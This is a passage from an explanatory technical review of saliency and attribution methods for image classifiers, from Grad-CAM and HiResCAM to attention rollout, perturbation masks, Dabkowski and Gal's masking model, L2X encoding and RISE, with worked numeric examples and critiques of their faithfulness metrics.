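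In the example, the derivatives are 0.75 for every fur cell and −0.25 for every rock cell. The weighted sums are therefore 3, 1.25, −0.75 and 1.5, the same as the contributions in the table. The ReLU sets the bottom left cell to zero, so the map adds up to 5.75 instead of 5 and is no longer an exact breakdown of the score.

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative cells are likely to belong to other classes. Without it, their localisation error rose from 59.7% to 75.0% in a test with one crop per photograph. The ReLU makes sense for finding the object, but it removes information about what counted against a class.

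Because programs usually rescale the finished map to a maximum of 1, its brightness does not show how large the score is. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat imperceptibly until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about $10^{-20}$, but Grad-CAM for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. The researchers took this as a sign of robustness. It also shows that a clear map for a class is no evidence that the model gives that class a high probability.

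### The early evidence

Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with earlier methods on ImageNet's localisation task. A photograph counts as correct only if the network's top prediction is the right label and the predicted box matches the annotated one. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of correctly labelled photographs with a wrong box.

| Method | Localisation error | Wrong label | Wrong box, given the right label |
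|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency map, VGG-16 | 61.12% | 30.38% | 44% |
| Class activation map, retrained VGG-16 | 57.20% | 33.40% | 36% |
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 56.51% | 30.38% | 38% |

Grad-CAM clearly beat the gradient map. It also narrowly beat the class activation map, even though its boxes were slightly worse, because it used the unmodified network, which classified images better. When the networks had five guesses, the class activation map had the lower error, at 45.14% against 46.41% for Grad-CAM.

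"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" tested how faithful heat maps are to the model by comparing them with occlusion maps, which record how far the class score falls as each patch of an image is covered in turn. Across 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for the class activation map and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. The paper concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful to the model than the existing methods.

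A correlation of 0.254 is weak. The ranking of locations in one map accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.254 squared). If the values were roughly normally distributed, the two maps would agree on which of two random locations matters more about 59% of the time, compared with 56% for guided backpropagation and 50% for guessing. The experiment supports the order of the methods but not the claim that Grad-CAM predicts what happens when someone covers part of the image. Some of the disagreement may come from the occlusion maps, which change with the size of the patch. Selvaraju and colleagues tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35 because the maps looked both sharp and smooth.

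### What averaging the gradients loses

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight for the whole image, but in networks without global average pooling, the same feature can raise the score in one place and lower it in another. Suppose a feature map has the value 3 in the top left cell, 1 in the top right and 0 elsewhere. The derivatives of the score are +1 at the top left, −1 at the top right and 0 elsewhere, and the score is $3 - 1 = 2$. Grad-CAM's weight is the average derivative, which is zero, so the feature map contributes nothing to the heatmap even though its top left cell added 3 to the score.

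Averaging can also highlight a location that does not affect the score. Suppose the top left cell has a value of 1 and a derivative of 2, while the bottom right cell has a value of 5 and a derivative of 0. The score of 2 comes entirely from the top left cell. The average derivative is 0.5, so Grad-CAM assigns 0.5 to the top left and 2.5 to the bottom right.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, keep the derivative at each location:

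$$H_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

This gives 3 and −1 for the first example and 2 and 0 for the second, which are the true contributions. HiResCAM is gradient times input, applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels. If a single fully connected layer follows those maps, the derivatives are that layer's weights, and the products add up to the score minus the bias. With several fully connected layers, the products are not guaranteed to add up this way, because the derivatives then hold only for small changes.

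HiResCAM's maps looked worse than Grad-CAM's in some respects. Draelos and Carin trained a ResNet-34 variant without pooling on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with outlined objects. Grad-CAM's maps overlapped the outlines by 31.8% on average, and HiResCAM's by 29.1%. For most classes, crowd workers also judged the Grad-CAM maps to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. But HiResCAM divides this network's score exactly among image locations, so Grad-CAM's maps were less accurate even though they looked more convincing. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with the object should never be used to judge whether an explanation is correct. In their chest scan examples, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, which could mislead a doctor into thinking the model had detected lung abnormalities from those areas, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

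Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested Grad-CAM on a network whose scores could not be affected by the bottom 24% of the photograph. To build it, they modified VGG-16 so that its last feature maps had 14 by 14 cells, then fixed at zero all the weights from the lowest nine rows to the next layer. The network still had the right label among its top five guesses for 87.0% of validation photographs, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

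They then made images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the invisible part. They scored heat maps by the L2 norm of their values in the invisible part, as a percentage of the L2 norm over the whole image. A uniform map would score 49. Grad-CAM scored 22.7 and HiResCAM 0.0.

Several variants of Grad-CAM had the same fault. *Grad-CAM++*, which computes the weights from higher-order derivatives, scored 28.8. *Score-CAM*, which masks the image with each feature map and measures the effect on the class score, scored 19.9. *Ablation-CAM*, which sets each feature map to zero and measures the drop in the class score, scored 21.0. All three still give each feature map a single weight, so estimating that weight better does not solve the problem.

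*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) is a compromise between using one weight per feature map and using all the derivatives. It arranges the derivatives in a matrix with a row for each location and a column for each feature map. Grad-CAM replaces each column with its average. SVD-Fusion CAM instead uses a singular value decomposition to break the matrix into patterns ordered by strength, and keeps up to three of the strongest.

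Each map's score was the share of its brightness inside a brain tumour, divided by the share of the image the tumour covered. At the same layer, the median score was 1.65 for Grad-CAM, 2.02 for HiResCAM and 2.19 for the new method. But even the five strongest patterns contained only 63% to 69% of the squared size of the derivatives, so the new method located tumours better than HiResCAM but discarded much of what determines the model's response to small changes.

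These differences disappear in many common networks. ResNets and DenseNets end in global average pooling, so at their last layer the derivatives of the class score with respect to a feature map are the same at every position, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map. For those networks, the main doubt is about mapping the grid back to the pixels.

### From grid cells back to pixels

A 3 by 3 filter combines each cell with its neighbours, so every further layer widens the area of the image that can influence a cell. In the experiment with the restricted VGG-16, the lowest nine of the 14 rows of cells had no effect on the score. HiResCAM was correctly dark there, and after enlargement it was dark over 61% of the photograph. But only pixels in the bottom 24% could not affect the score. Pixels in the remaining 37% could still affect it by influencing cells higher up, and the map did not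 show this.

*FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) suggests that such distant influence occurs in practice. Zhang and Günther took one cell of the last feature maps at a time and changed the photograph in 500 small steps to push that cell's activations towards zero. The pixels that changed most show where the cell gets its information. When ResNet-101 was given a photograph of a bear, some cells depended on a small area such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In the shallowest of the face recognition networks, cells mostly depended on the pixels beneath them. In the deeper ones, cells at the top of the grid depended on the centre of the face.

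Zhang and Günther conclude that enlarging the grid is unreliable for deep networks. Their evidence is pictures for one ImageNet photograph and one face, so it shows that the assumption can fail but not how often or how badly. Because their procedure uses gradients, it may also miss pixels whose influence has levelled off.

Small objects would be a problem even if every cell reflected only the pixels beneath it. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue from geometry that an object should cover at least about four cells, two in each direction, for the map's peak to fall on it reliably. On a 7 by 7 grid, that is 8% of the image. In their brain scans, pituitary tumours covered 0.9 of a cell on average, and Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the tumour in only 1.3% of cases. Their own method reached 7.3% with the last layer alone and 27.7% when that layer was combined with an earlier one of 30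 by 30 cells.

### Attention in place of feature maps

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps at its end. It cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into, for example, 196 patches of 16 by 16 and turns each into a vector called a token. It adds a classification token, which belongs to no patch, and passes all the tokens through a series of blocks. In each block, several attention heads mix information between tokens:

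$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

Three different linear functions map each token to a query, a key and a value, which are the token's rows in $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The number of entries in a query is $d$. Row $i$ of $A$ contains the attention weights of token $i$, which add up to 1, and the head's output for that token is the average of the values under those weights. A skip connection adds this output to the token. After the last block, the model computes the class scores from the classification token alone.

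Grad-CAM works poorly on the last output of a transformer that classifies from the classification token alone, because the derivative of the class score with respect to every patch token there is zero. The classification token's attention weights in the last block are an imperfect replacement, because by then each patch's token also contains information from other patches.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which follows the mixing through all the blocks. It averages the attention matrices over the heads, adds the identity matrix $I$ for the skip connection, and multiplies the results from the last block $B$ back to the first:

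$$\hat{A}^{(b)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(b)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{A}^{(B)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that each entry is calculated by multiplying the weights along each path from an input token to an output token, then adding up the products for all the paths.

For example, a transformer might have two blocks and three tokens: the classification token, a bear patch and a snow patch. In the last block, the classification token's attention weights are $(0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$. In the first block, the three tokens' attention weights are $(0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$, $(0.2, 0.4, 0.4)$ and $(0.2, 0.2, 0.6)$, respectively. Rollout then gives the classification token 0.46, the bear 0.22 and the snow 0.32.

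Rollout gives the snow more weight than the bear for every class, because it doesn't use the class scores. It also leaves out the value vectors and all the layers outside the attention heads, and it doesn't show whether attention to a patch raised or lowered a score.

### How Chefer, Gur and Wolf bring in the class

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) replaces the attention weights with a measure of how much each weight supported a chosen class. The method computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every attention weight. It then distributes relevance backwards from the class through all the layers, as in layer-wise relevance propagation, until every attention weight has a share $R$. At layers with learned weights, it counts only the inputs that made a non-negative contribution.

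The two inputs to a skip connection can nearly cancel, which inflates their relevances under the basic rule. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two inputs' total relevances so that each gets a share in proportion to its absolute size. If a skip connection with a relevance of 1 adds 1000 and −999, each input gets about 0.5. This keeps the numbers stable and preserves the total relevance, but here it gives positive relevance to the −999 input, which reduced the sum.

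The method then multiplies derivative by relevance for each attention weight, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads $h$. The rest works like rollout:

$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\left[\left(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\right)^+\right], \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(B)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(2)}\bar{A}^{(1)}$$

The heat map is the classification token's row of $C$, without the token's own entry, arranged as a grid and enlarged.

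In the example, suppose that the derivatives of the "polar bear" score for the classification token's weights in the last block are $(0, 2, -1)$ and the relevances are $(0.1, 0.6, 0.3)$. The products are $(0, 1.2, -0.3)$. Removing the negative one and adding the identity gives $(1, 1.2, 0)$. In the first block, suppose the only positive product is 0.5, for the bear token's attention to the snow patch. The bear token's row is then $(0, 1, 0.5)$, and the final row is

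$$1 \cdot (1, 0, 0) + 1.2 \cdot (0, 1, 0.5) + 0 \cdot (0, 0, 1) = (1, 1.2, 0.6)$$

The bear now gets 1.2 and the snow 0.6. The snow's direct contribution in the last block was negative, so the method dropped it, but some of the snow's information had already entered the bear token in the first block. Another class would have different derivatives and therefore a different map. The numbers do not add up to the class score, because the method multiplies relevances by derivatives and drops the negative products.

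The derivatives make the map depend on the class. Chefer and colleagues found that relevance propagation alone gave almost the same map for every class, which fits what Sixt and colleagues found about rules that use only positive contributions.

Chefer and colleagues tested their method on a vision transformer with ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. When they removed the pixels with the highest values first, the area under the accuracy curve was 17.0 for their method, 20.1 for rollout, 24.0 for the last block's attention weights and 34.1 for an adapted Grad-CAM (lower is better). When they removed the pixels with the lowest values first, their method scored 54.2 and rollout 53.1 (higher is better). Rollout probably does this well without using the class because most of these photographs show one main object. For photographs with objects from two classes, rollout still gives one map,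 while in Chefer and colleagues' examples their method highlights a different object for each class.

Most of the improvement came from combining derivatives with relevance, and little from following the mixing through all the blocks. Using only the last block, the method scored 18.0 on the first test, still better than rollout.

Chefer and colleagues later published a simpler method, TransMM, which weights the attention by its derivatives. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) refines TransMM with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express a token as a combination of a few features that people can interpret more easily. For each patch, Šula multiplies the strength of each feature by the derivative of the class score with respect to that feature. The results determine how much to strengthen or weaken the attention to that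 patch before TransMM combines the blocks.

On chest X-rays, endoscopy images and natural photographs, this improved TransMM by 9.7% to 43.0% on a measure of how well a patch's attribution correlates with the effect of altering it, and by 1.8% to 10.8% on a test that removes pixels in order of importance. These are relative gains. Raising a correlation from 0.20 to 0.28, for example, would be a 40% improvement, but the map would still be a poor guide to the effect of altering a patch.

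## Sufficient and necessary regions: masks and the method of Dabkowski and Gal

Covering part of an image and running the classifier again directly tests how much that part matters. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. This method, called occlusion, uses no gradients and assumes nothing about the network's layers. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

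Occlusion covers one patch at a time, so it can miss evidence that appears twice in the image. In the imagined photograph of two polar bears, the score is $S = 6\max(L, R) + 2N = 8$. Covering the left bear lowers the score to 7.4, covering the right bear leaves it at 8, and covering the snow lowers it to 6. An occlusion map would show the snow as the most important region, even though the bears supply 6 of the 8 points. Only covering both bears at once reveals their full contribution, but a grid of 7 by 7 patches has about 563 trillion combinations, too many to try.

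### Optimising a mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, searched for the right combination by gradient descent on a mask, an array with a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel. A value of 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it, for instance with a blurred version. They described two searches. The "deletion game" removes as little as possible while making class $c$ as improbable as possible, and the "preservation game" keeps as little as possible while making it as probable as possible:

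$$m_{\text{del}} = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x, m)), \qquad m_{\text{pres}} = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(\Phi(x, m))$$

Here $\Phi(x, m)$ is the photograph $x$ after applying the mask $m$, $f_c$ is the probability of class $c$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each deleted or kept pixel.

If removal means multiplying by the mask, the derivative of $f_c$ with respect to the mask at the unaltered photograph is input times gradient. The search recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can take earlier changes into account. In the example with two bears, it would dim the left bear until the right one set the maximum, then start dimming the right one as well.

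Anyone can check such a mask by editing the image. For a photograph of a truck, an earlier method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring a box there raised the probability of the correct class from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box chosen from the optimised mask lowered it substantially. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce, and blurring each separately confirmed that the spoon mattered more. Fong and Vedaldi suspected that the training photographs for this class contained more spoons than jars, which seemed true of those they examined. They also used masks to compare the importance of eyes and feet in 3,558 photographs of animals from 76 classes. In every class, eyes were more important on average.

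### What is enough and what is indispensable

Dabkowski and Gal call the region sought in the preservation game the smallest sufficient region, and the region sought in the deletion game the smallest destroying region. They used Fong and Vedaldi's procedure to find both in a photograph of seals. The sufficient region was tiny and showed parts of one seal's face, including the whiskers. From this region, the classifier was over 90% confident in "seal", although a person would struggle to recognise the animal. The destroying region was much larger because it had to remove the evidence for every seal.

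The two regions are different, but they usually have to overlap. Suppose that showing more of the image never lowers the class probability. If a sufficient region and a destroying region shared no pixels, removing the destroying region would leave the sufficient one intact, and the classifier would still be confident.

Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *SUNY*, draw separate maps for necessity and sufficiency. For a photograph labelled "dog-sled", their maps mark the sled as necessary and the dog as sufficient. They measure both by degree: necessity is the fraction of the probability lost when a feature is removed, and sufficiency is the fraction that remains when everything else is removed. If adding evidence never lowers the probability, the sled cannot be strictly necessary while the dog is strictly sufficient, but each can be so to a degree. Under that assumption, if the dog alone preserved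 60% of the probability, removing the sled could reduce it by at most 40%.

### Removing evidence adds evidence

A network has no input that represents a missing region, so removing a region means replacing it with something else. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a green patch, which may suggest grass and so raise the probability of "giraffe". The outline of a patch can also mislead the network. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, note that a classifier may classify an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon.

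Optimisation makes the problem worse because it selects for such side effects. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that changes a photograph almost imperceptibly, yet the classifier no longer recognises the tabby cat in it. Some of Fong and Vedaldi's early masks added swirls along the rim of a cup or sharp patterns in the sky and left the object in place. These masks lower the class probability as intended, but they show a weakness of the network rather than the part of the image it normally relies on.

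The main remedies change what replaces the removed pixels and restrict the shape of the mask. Instead of multiplying the image by the mask, Dabkowski and Gal blend it with an alternative image $A$:

$$\Phi(X, M) = X \odot M + A \odot (1 - M)$$

If $A$ is a strongly blurred copy of the photograph, the mask can only add blur, which makes fine adversarial patterns much harder to create. But blur leaves broad shapes and colours, so it removes little evidence from a photograph of a seashore or a mountain. A random colour with added noise removes more, and is harder to exploit through the mask because it is unpredictable.

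To keep the mask smooth, they penalise its total variation, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring values:

$$TV(M) = \sum_{i,j} (M_{ij} - M_{i,j+1})^2 + \sum_{i,j} (M_{ij} - M_{i+1,j})^2$$

For a row of four pixels, the mask $(0, 1, 0, 1)$ has a total variation of 3, $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ has 1, and the gradual transition $(0, \tfrac13, \tfrac23, 1)$ has $\tfrac13$. All three keep half of the row, so the penalty favours connected regions with soft edges. Fong and Vedaldi used a similar penalty. They also optimised a coarse 28 by 28 mask before enlarging it, and shifted the image randomly by a few pixels so that the mask could not depend on exact positions.

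### The objective of Dabkowski and Gal

Dabkowski and Gal wanted one mask that would work in both ways: the classifier should recognise the class from what the mask keeps and fail to recognise it from the rest. Let $p_{\text{kept}}$ be the probability of the class when the image shows only what the mask keeps, and $p_{\text{rest}}$ its probability when the image shows only the rest. They minimise

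$$L = \lambda_1 TV + \lambda_2 AV - \log p_{\text{kept}} + \lambda_3\, p_{\text{rest}}^{\lambda_4}$$

The first term makes the mask smooth, and the second, where $AV$ is the average mask value, makes it small. The third is large when the kept region does not support the class, and the fourth is large when the rest of the image still does. Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game has no term like the third.

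The exponent $\lambda_4$ keeps the objective sensitive to the remaining probability when that probability is already low. With $\lambda_3 = 5$ and no exponent, reducing the probability from 0.01 to 0.001 would lower the objective by only 0.045. With $\lambda_4 = 0.3$, the same reduction lowers it by 0.63.

Dabkowski and Gal give the other two weights as $\lambda_1 = 10$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.001$. With these values, keeping the whole image would add 0.001 to the loss, while one sharp step between two neighbouring pixels would add 10, so they probably printed the two in the wrong order.

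The two bears show how the terms interact. Suppose that the left bear covers 20% of the photograph and the right bear 5%, that the only other class always has a score of 5, and that the weight on area is 10. Leaving out the smoothness term, the objective is:

| Region kept by the mask | Area | Kept region | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5.01 | 4.93 | 9.93 |
| Right bear | 0.5 | 0.51 | 4.93 | 5.94 |
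| Left bear | 2 | 0.31 | 4.87 | 7.18 |
| Both bears | 2.5 | 0.31 | 2.00 | 4.82 |
| Whole photograph | 10 | 0.05 | 1.11 | 11.16 |

The best of these masks keeps both bears. Without the last term, the best mask would keep only the right bear, which is the smallest sufficient region, with a total of 1.01. The combined objective therefore finds all the evidence for the class here, but the resulting mask doesn't show that one small bear would have been enough.

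### A network that draws the mask

Optimising a mask separately for each photograph is slow. Fong and Vedaldi used 300 steps, each with a forward and backward pass through the classifier. The mask can also overfit to the photograph. Dabkowski and Gal instead trained a second network, the masking model, to produce a mask in one pass for any photograph and any chosen class. They trained it on 250,000 ImageNet photographs by minimising the objective above, which requires gradients from the classifier. After training, the masking model runs without the classifier.

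The masking model is a U-Net, a network that first shrinks an image to coarse feature maps and then enlarges them again, adding back finer detail at each stage. Its first half is a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, with fixed weights. At the coarsest level, a class selector suppresses locations that do not match the chosen class $s$:

$$Y_{ij} = X_{ij}\,\sigma(X_{ij}^\top C_s)$$

Here $X_{ij}$ is the feature vector at a location, $C_s$ is a learned vector for the class, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A location keeps 95% of its strength if the product $X_{ij}^\top C_s$ is 3, and 5% if it is −3.

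The second half of the network doubles the resolution several times. Each time, it combines the enlarged maps with the ResNet's feature maps at that scale, which lets the mask follow the edges of objects. The last layer outputs two maps, $C_0$ and $C_1$, and the mask is $|C_0| / (|C_0| + |C_1|)$. Dabkowski and Gal chose this formula because the network did not train properly with a sigmoid. The mask has a quarter of the photograph's height and width, and a final step enlarges it.

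When Dabkowski and Gal always supplied the correct class during training, the masking model learned to ignore the selector and marked the dominant object. They therefore supplied a false class 30% of the time. In those cases they applied only the area penalty, which the model can reduce only by emptying the mask. They also drew a new alternative image $A$ at every step, a blurred copy half of the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, so that the model could not adapt to one kind of replacement.

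The finished model processed more than 100 photographs a second on a standard graphics processor, fast enough for video.

### The cropping metric and the results of 2017

To test a mask without relying on the classifier's response to masked images, Dabkowski and Gal cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the whole highlighted region, resized it and gave it to the classifier. Their metric is

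$$s(a, p) = \log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log(p)$$

where $a$ is the rectangle's share of the image area and $p$ is the probability of the class for the crop. Lower is better. A crop of 25% of the image with $p = 0.9$ scores $-1.39 + 0.11 = -1.28$, while the whole image with the same probability scores 0.11. A crop of 25% that also reduced the probability to a quarter, 0.225, would score 0.11 as well. The floor of 0.05 prevents tiny crops from earning extreme scores.

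The metric closely matches the definition of a sufficient region, but it uses rectangular crops. If the two bears stood at opposite edges of the photograph, a crop containing both would also include everything between them.

The researchers used this metric and the localisation error to compare methods on GoogLeNet, taking the error rates of the earlier methods from Fong and Vedaldi:

| | Localisation error | Cropping metric |
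|---|---|---|
| True boxes | 0% | 0.284 |
| Masking model | 36.9% | 0.318 |
| Gradient saliency map | 41.7% | 0.451 |
| Optimised mask | 43.1% | not given |
| Box over the central half of the image | 46.3% | 0.645 |
| Whole image | 59.7% | 1.366 |

These error rates can't be compared with the competition results of Simonyan and colleagues, because here each method received the correct label and could fail only by misplacing the box. The central box did fairly well because many ImageNet photographs have a large object in the middle. The rule for turning a map into a box also affects the error rate. Fong and Vedaldi tried three rules, and the gradient's error ranged from 41.7% to 46.0%.

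The masking model clearly located objects better than competing methods from 2017, but that does not make its maps better explanations. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected their method to do especially well at localisation, since the smallest region whose deletion destroys a classification may be only part of an object, or a spurious cue such as the spoon.

The cropping metric depends more on the classifier. If the classifier were detecting snow, a tight crop of the bear would score badly. But GoogLeNet recognised most objects well from their true boxes, so a model that merely outlined the labelled object would also have scored well. The true boxes scored better than the masking model, even though they were chosen without reference to GoogLeNet.

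Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, found the metric even less discriminating with a ResNet-50. A fixed box covering the central half of every image scored −0.09, better than nearly all the masking models they trained.

### Outlining objects instead of explaining the classifier

A masking model might learn to locate objects and draw them, whatever the classifier does. Dabkowski and Gal's model started with a ResNet-50 that could already recognise the ImageNet classes. After training, it no longer uses the classifier, so replacing all the classifier's weights with random numbers would leave the maps unchanged. The masking model predicts, from the photograph alone, which region the classifier usually needs for such photographs. If a rare watermark determines the classifier's output for one photograph,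 the masking model may never have had the chance to learn this.

The training does tie the masking model to the classifier, though. For a snow detector, a mask that kept only the bear would do badly on both the third and fourth terms of the objective, so training would push the mask towards the snow. Some published examples fit this. Masks for skis and for bearskins, the tall fur hats, included some of the surroundings, which Dabkowski and Gal attribute to the classifier's need for context. Masks trained on AlexNet, an older and weaker network, were somewhat larger than those trained on GoogLeNet or ResNet-50. The GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 masks were very similar, with localisation errors of 36.9% and 36.7%. The two classifiers may use the same regions, or the masking model may draw the same objects for both.

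Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that their model might have its own biases, but say that, according to their metrics, these do not seem to affect how well it finds biases in classifiers. However, neither metric measures this. A suitable test would check whether the mask covers a spurious cue that the classifier is known to rely on.

Dabkowski and Gal also trained a masking model from random starting weights on CIFAR-10, using a classifier with 92% accuracy. The resulting masks still showed recognisable objects, so the method does not depend on pretraining. They published only sample masks from this experiment, without scores. A randomly initialised model can learn to outline objects because an outline is a good solution whenever the classifier relies on the object.

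Another weakness is that the false labels teach the model to return an empty mask for any class that is not the photograph's true label, even if the classifier gives that class a high probability. Dabkowski and Gal present empty masks for absent classes, such as "Irish setter" in a photograph without one, as a success. But if the classifier had wrongly reported an Irish setter, the user would want to know which region caused the mistake, and training pushes the model to show none.

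Phang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that outlining an object and explaining a classifier are different goals. They trained some masking models against one fixed classifier and others against a changing pool of classifiers. Models of the second kind are trained to find regions that any classifier might use, so they are less suitable for explaining a particular one. Yet they had the lower localisation error, 33.4% compared with 35.7%, when both kinds used the best combination of training objectives. Like Dabkowski and Gal's objective, that combination rewarded masks that kept a recognisable region and left an uninformative remainder. With the fixed classifier, using only one of these two objectives raised the error to about 40%.

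Their masking models read the classifier's own feature maps, so randomizing the classifier's weights changes the masks. Training on ten photographs per class gave an error only 0.7 points higher than training on the full set for the same number of steps. Feature maps from the last two groups of layers were enough as input, which suggests that the classifier had already largely located the object.

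### Answers encoded in the mask

A mask can also reveal the class through its shape or position, not just through the pixels it shows. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Have We Learned to Explain?* with L2X, a method that trains two networks together. A selector chooses pixels, and a predictor names the class from those pixels. When the selector could choose only one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, the predictor was still right 96.0% of the time. One pixel's value does not identify the digit. The selector had classified the digit from the full image, and the predictor had learned which pixel positions went with which digit.

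To expose such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images with pixels removed at random. Random choices contain no code, so the evaluator had to learn what the pixel values themselves reveal. Its accuracy on L2X's single pixels was 11.4%, close to guessing. Their own method, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random selections in the same way. On REAL-X's selections, that predictor was 93.8% accurate and EVAL-X was 86.7% accurate. Two radiologists compared the selections of four methods on 50 chest X-rays, judging whether each showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and L2X had 3.57.

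Jethani and colleagues prove that encoding is the best strategy when the selector and predictor are trained together, the image determines the label, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and the objective penalises every extra pixel selected. The proof does not cover Dabkowski and Gal's method, because their classifier is fixed and so cannot learn a new code. Jethani and colleagues instead criticise that method because masked images differ from those the classifier was trained on, so its output for them may be unreliable.

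Even so, a fixed classifier already responds to some patterns in masks, as the tabby cat showed, and a masking model could learn to exploit them. In the cropping metric, however, the mask determines only where the crop's edges fall. GoogLeNet still recognised objects in the crops, so the masks cannot have worked mainly through adversarial patterns. The changing classifiers of Phang and colleagues are more exposed to encoding because they continue to learn from masked images.

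Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define an explanation as encoding if the method's choice of inputs gives information about the label beyond what the values of those inputs give. In their example, an input has three random bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label copies $a$ with probability 0.9 if $c = 1$, and copies $b$ with probability 0.9 if $c = 0$. A method shows $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$. Given only that $a = 1$, the label is 1 with probability 0.7. If we also know that the method chose to show $a$, then $c$ must be 1, so the probability is 0.9.

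The same thing can happen in an image. Puli and colleagues describe a picture in which the colour of one half determines which of two animals in the other half sets the label. A mask showing only the deciding animal hides the colour that controlled the choice. They prove that EVAL-X can miss such cases. If the method may show only one bit, EVAL-X scores the encoding explanation above one that always shows $c$. Their alternative, STRIPE-X, also measures how much information the choice itself adds, and always ranks encoding explanations below non-encoding ones.

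Maps made for a chosen class can make that class appear more likely than it is, a related problem that *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) calls leakage. Suppose a classifier gives "seal" and "sea lion" 50% each. A mask for "seal" keeps the evidence for a seal and removes the evidence for a sea lion, so a user who sees only the masked image may think the classifier was certain.

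### RISE and the learned explainers of 2026

RISE avoids both optimisation and training. Petsiuk and colleagues apply many random masks to an image and define the importance of a pixel as the average class probability over the masks that keep it:

$$S(i) = \mathbb{E}_M\left[f_c(X \odot M) \mid M_i = 1\right]$$

Each mask starts as a small grid whose cells are set to 0 or 1 at random. The grid is then enlarged smoothly and shifted by a random amount. The masks are not fitted to the classifier, so they cannot be tailored to its weaknesses, and the method needs only the classifier's outputs.

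Combining regions fixes the error that occlusion made with the two bears. If each region is kept half the time and the class score replaces the probability, the left bear gets 7, the right bear 6.7 and the snow 6.35. A region with no influence would still get 5.35, the average over all masks, so only differences between values are meaningful. For a photograph of sheep in which a ResNet-50 also predicted a cow, RISE showed that the "cow" was a black sheep. The disadvantage is that each map requires many runs of the classifier.

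The extremal perturbations method, a 2019 successor to Fong and Vedaldi's, fixes the area of the mask in advance and searches for the smooth mask of that size with the greatest effect. This removes the need to balance area against probability with an arbitrary weight.

Later papers also train explainers. *Learning to Explain* (2023) also learns the value that replaces masked parts, since painting a region black removes nothing if it is already black. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a network to rank regions so that the class probability falls quickly when the top regions are removed and rises quickly when they are restored. Ranking has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth approximation during training. To keep the network from exploiting single pixels, they rank the cells of a grid whose size and position change at random.

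For a vision transformer, their explainer takes 0.016 seconds per image, compared with 1.17 seconds for TIS, a method that removes sets of patches. It did slightly better than TIS when the top regions were removed and slightly worse when they were restored. By default it explains the class that the classifier predicted, so it can be used to explain misclassifications. For a photograph wrongly labelled "can opener", it highlighted bottle caps.

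The old objection about outlines still applies, because the explainer builds on DINOv3, a separate pretrained vision model, and its maps closely follow object boundaries. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that the scores they optimise are only proxies for explanation quality and depend on the replacement image. They also have to train a new explainer for each classifier.

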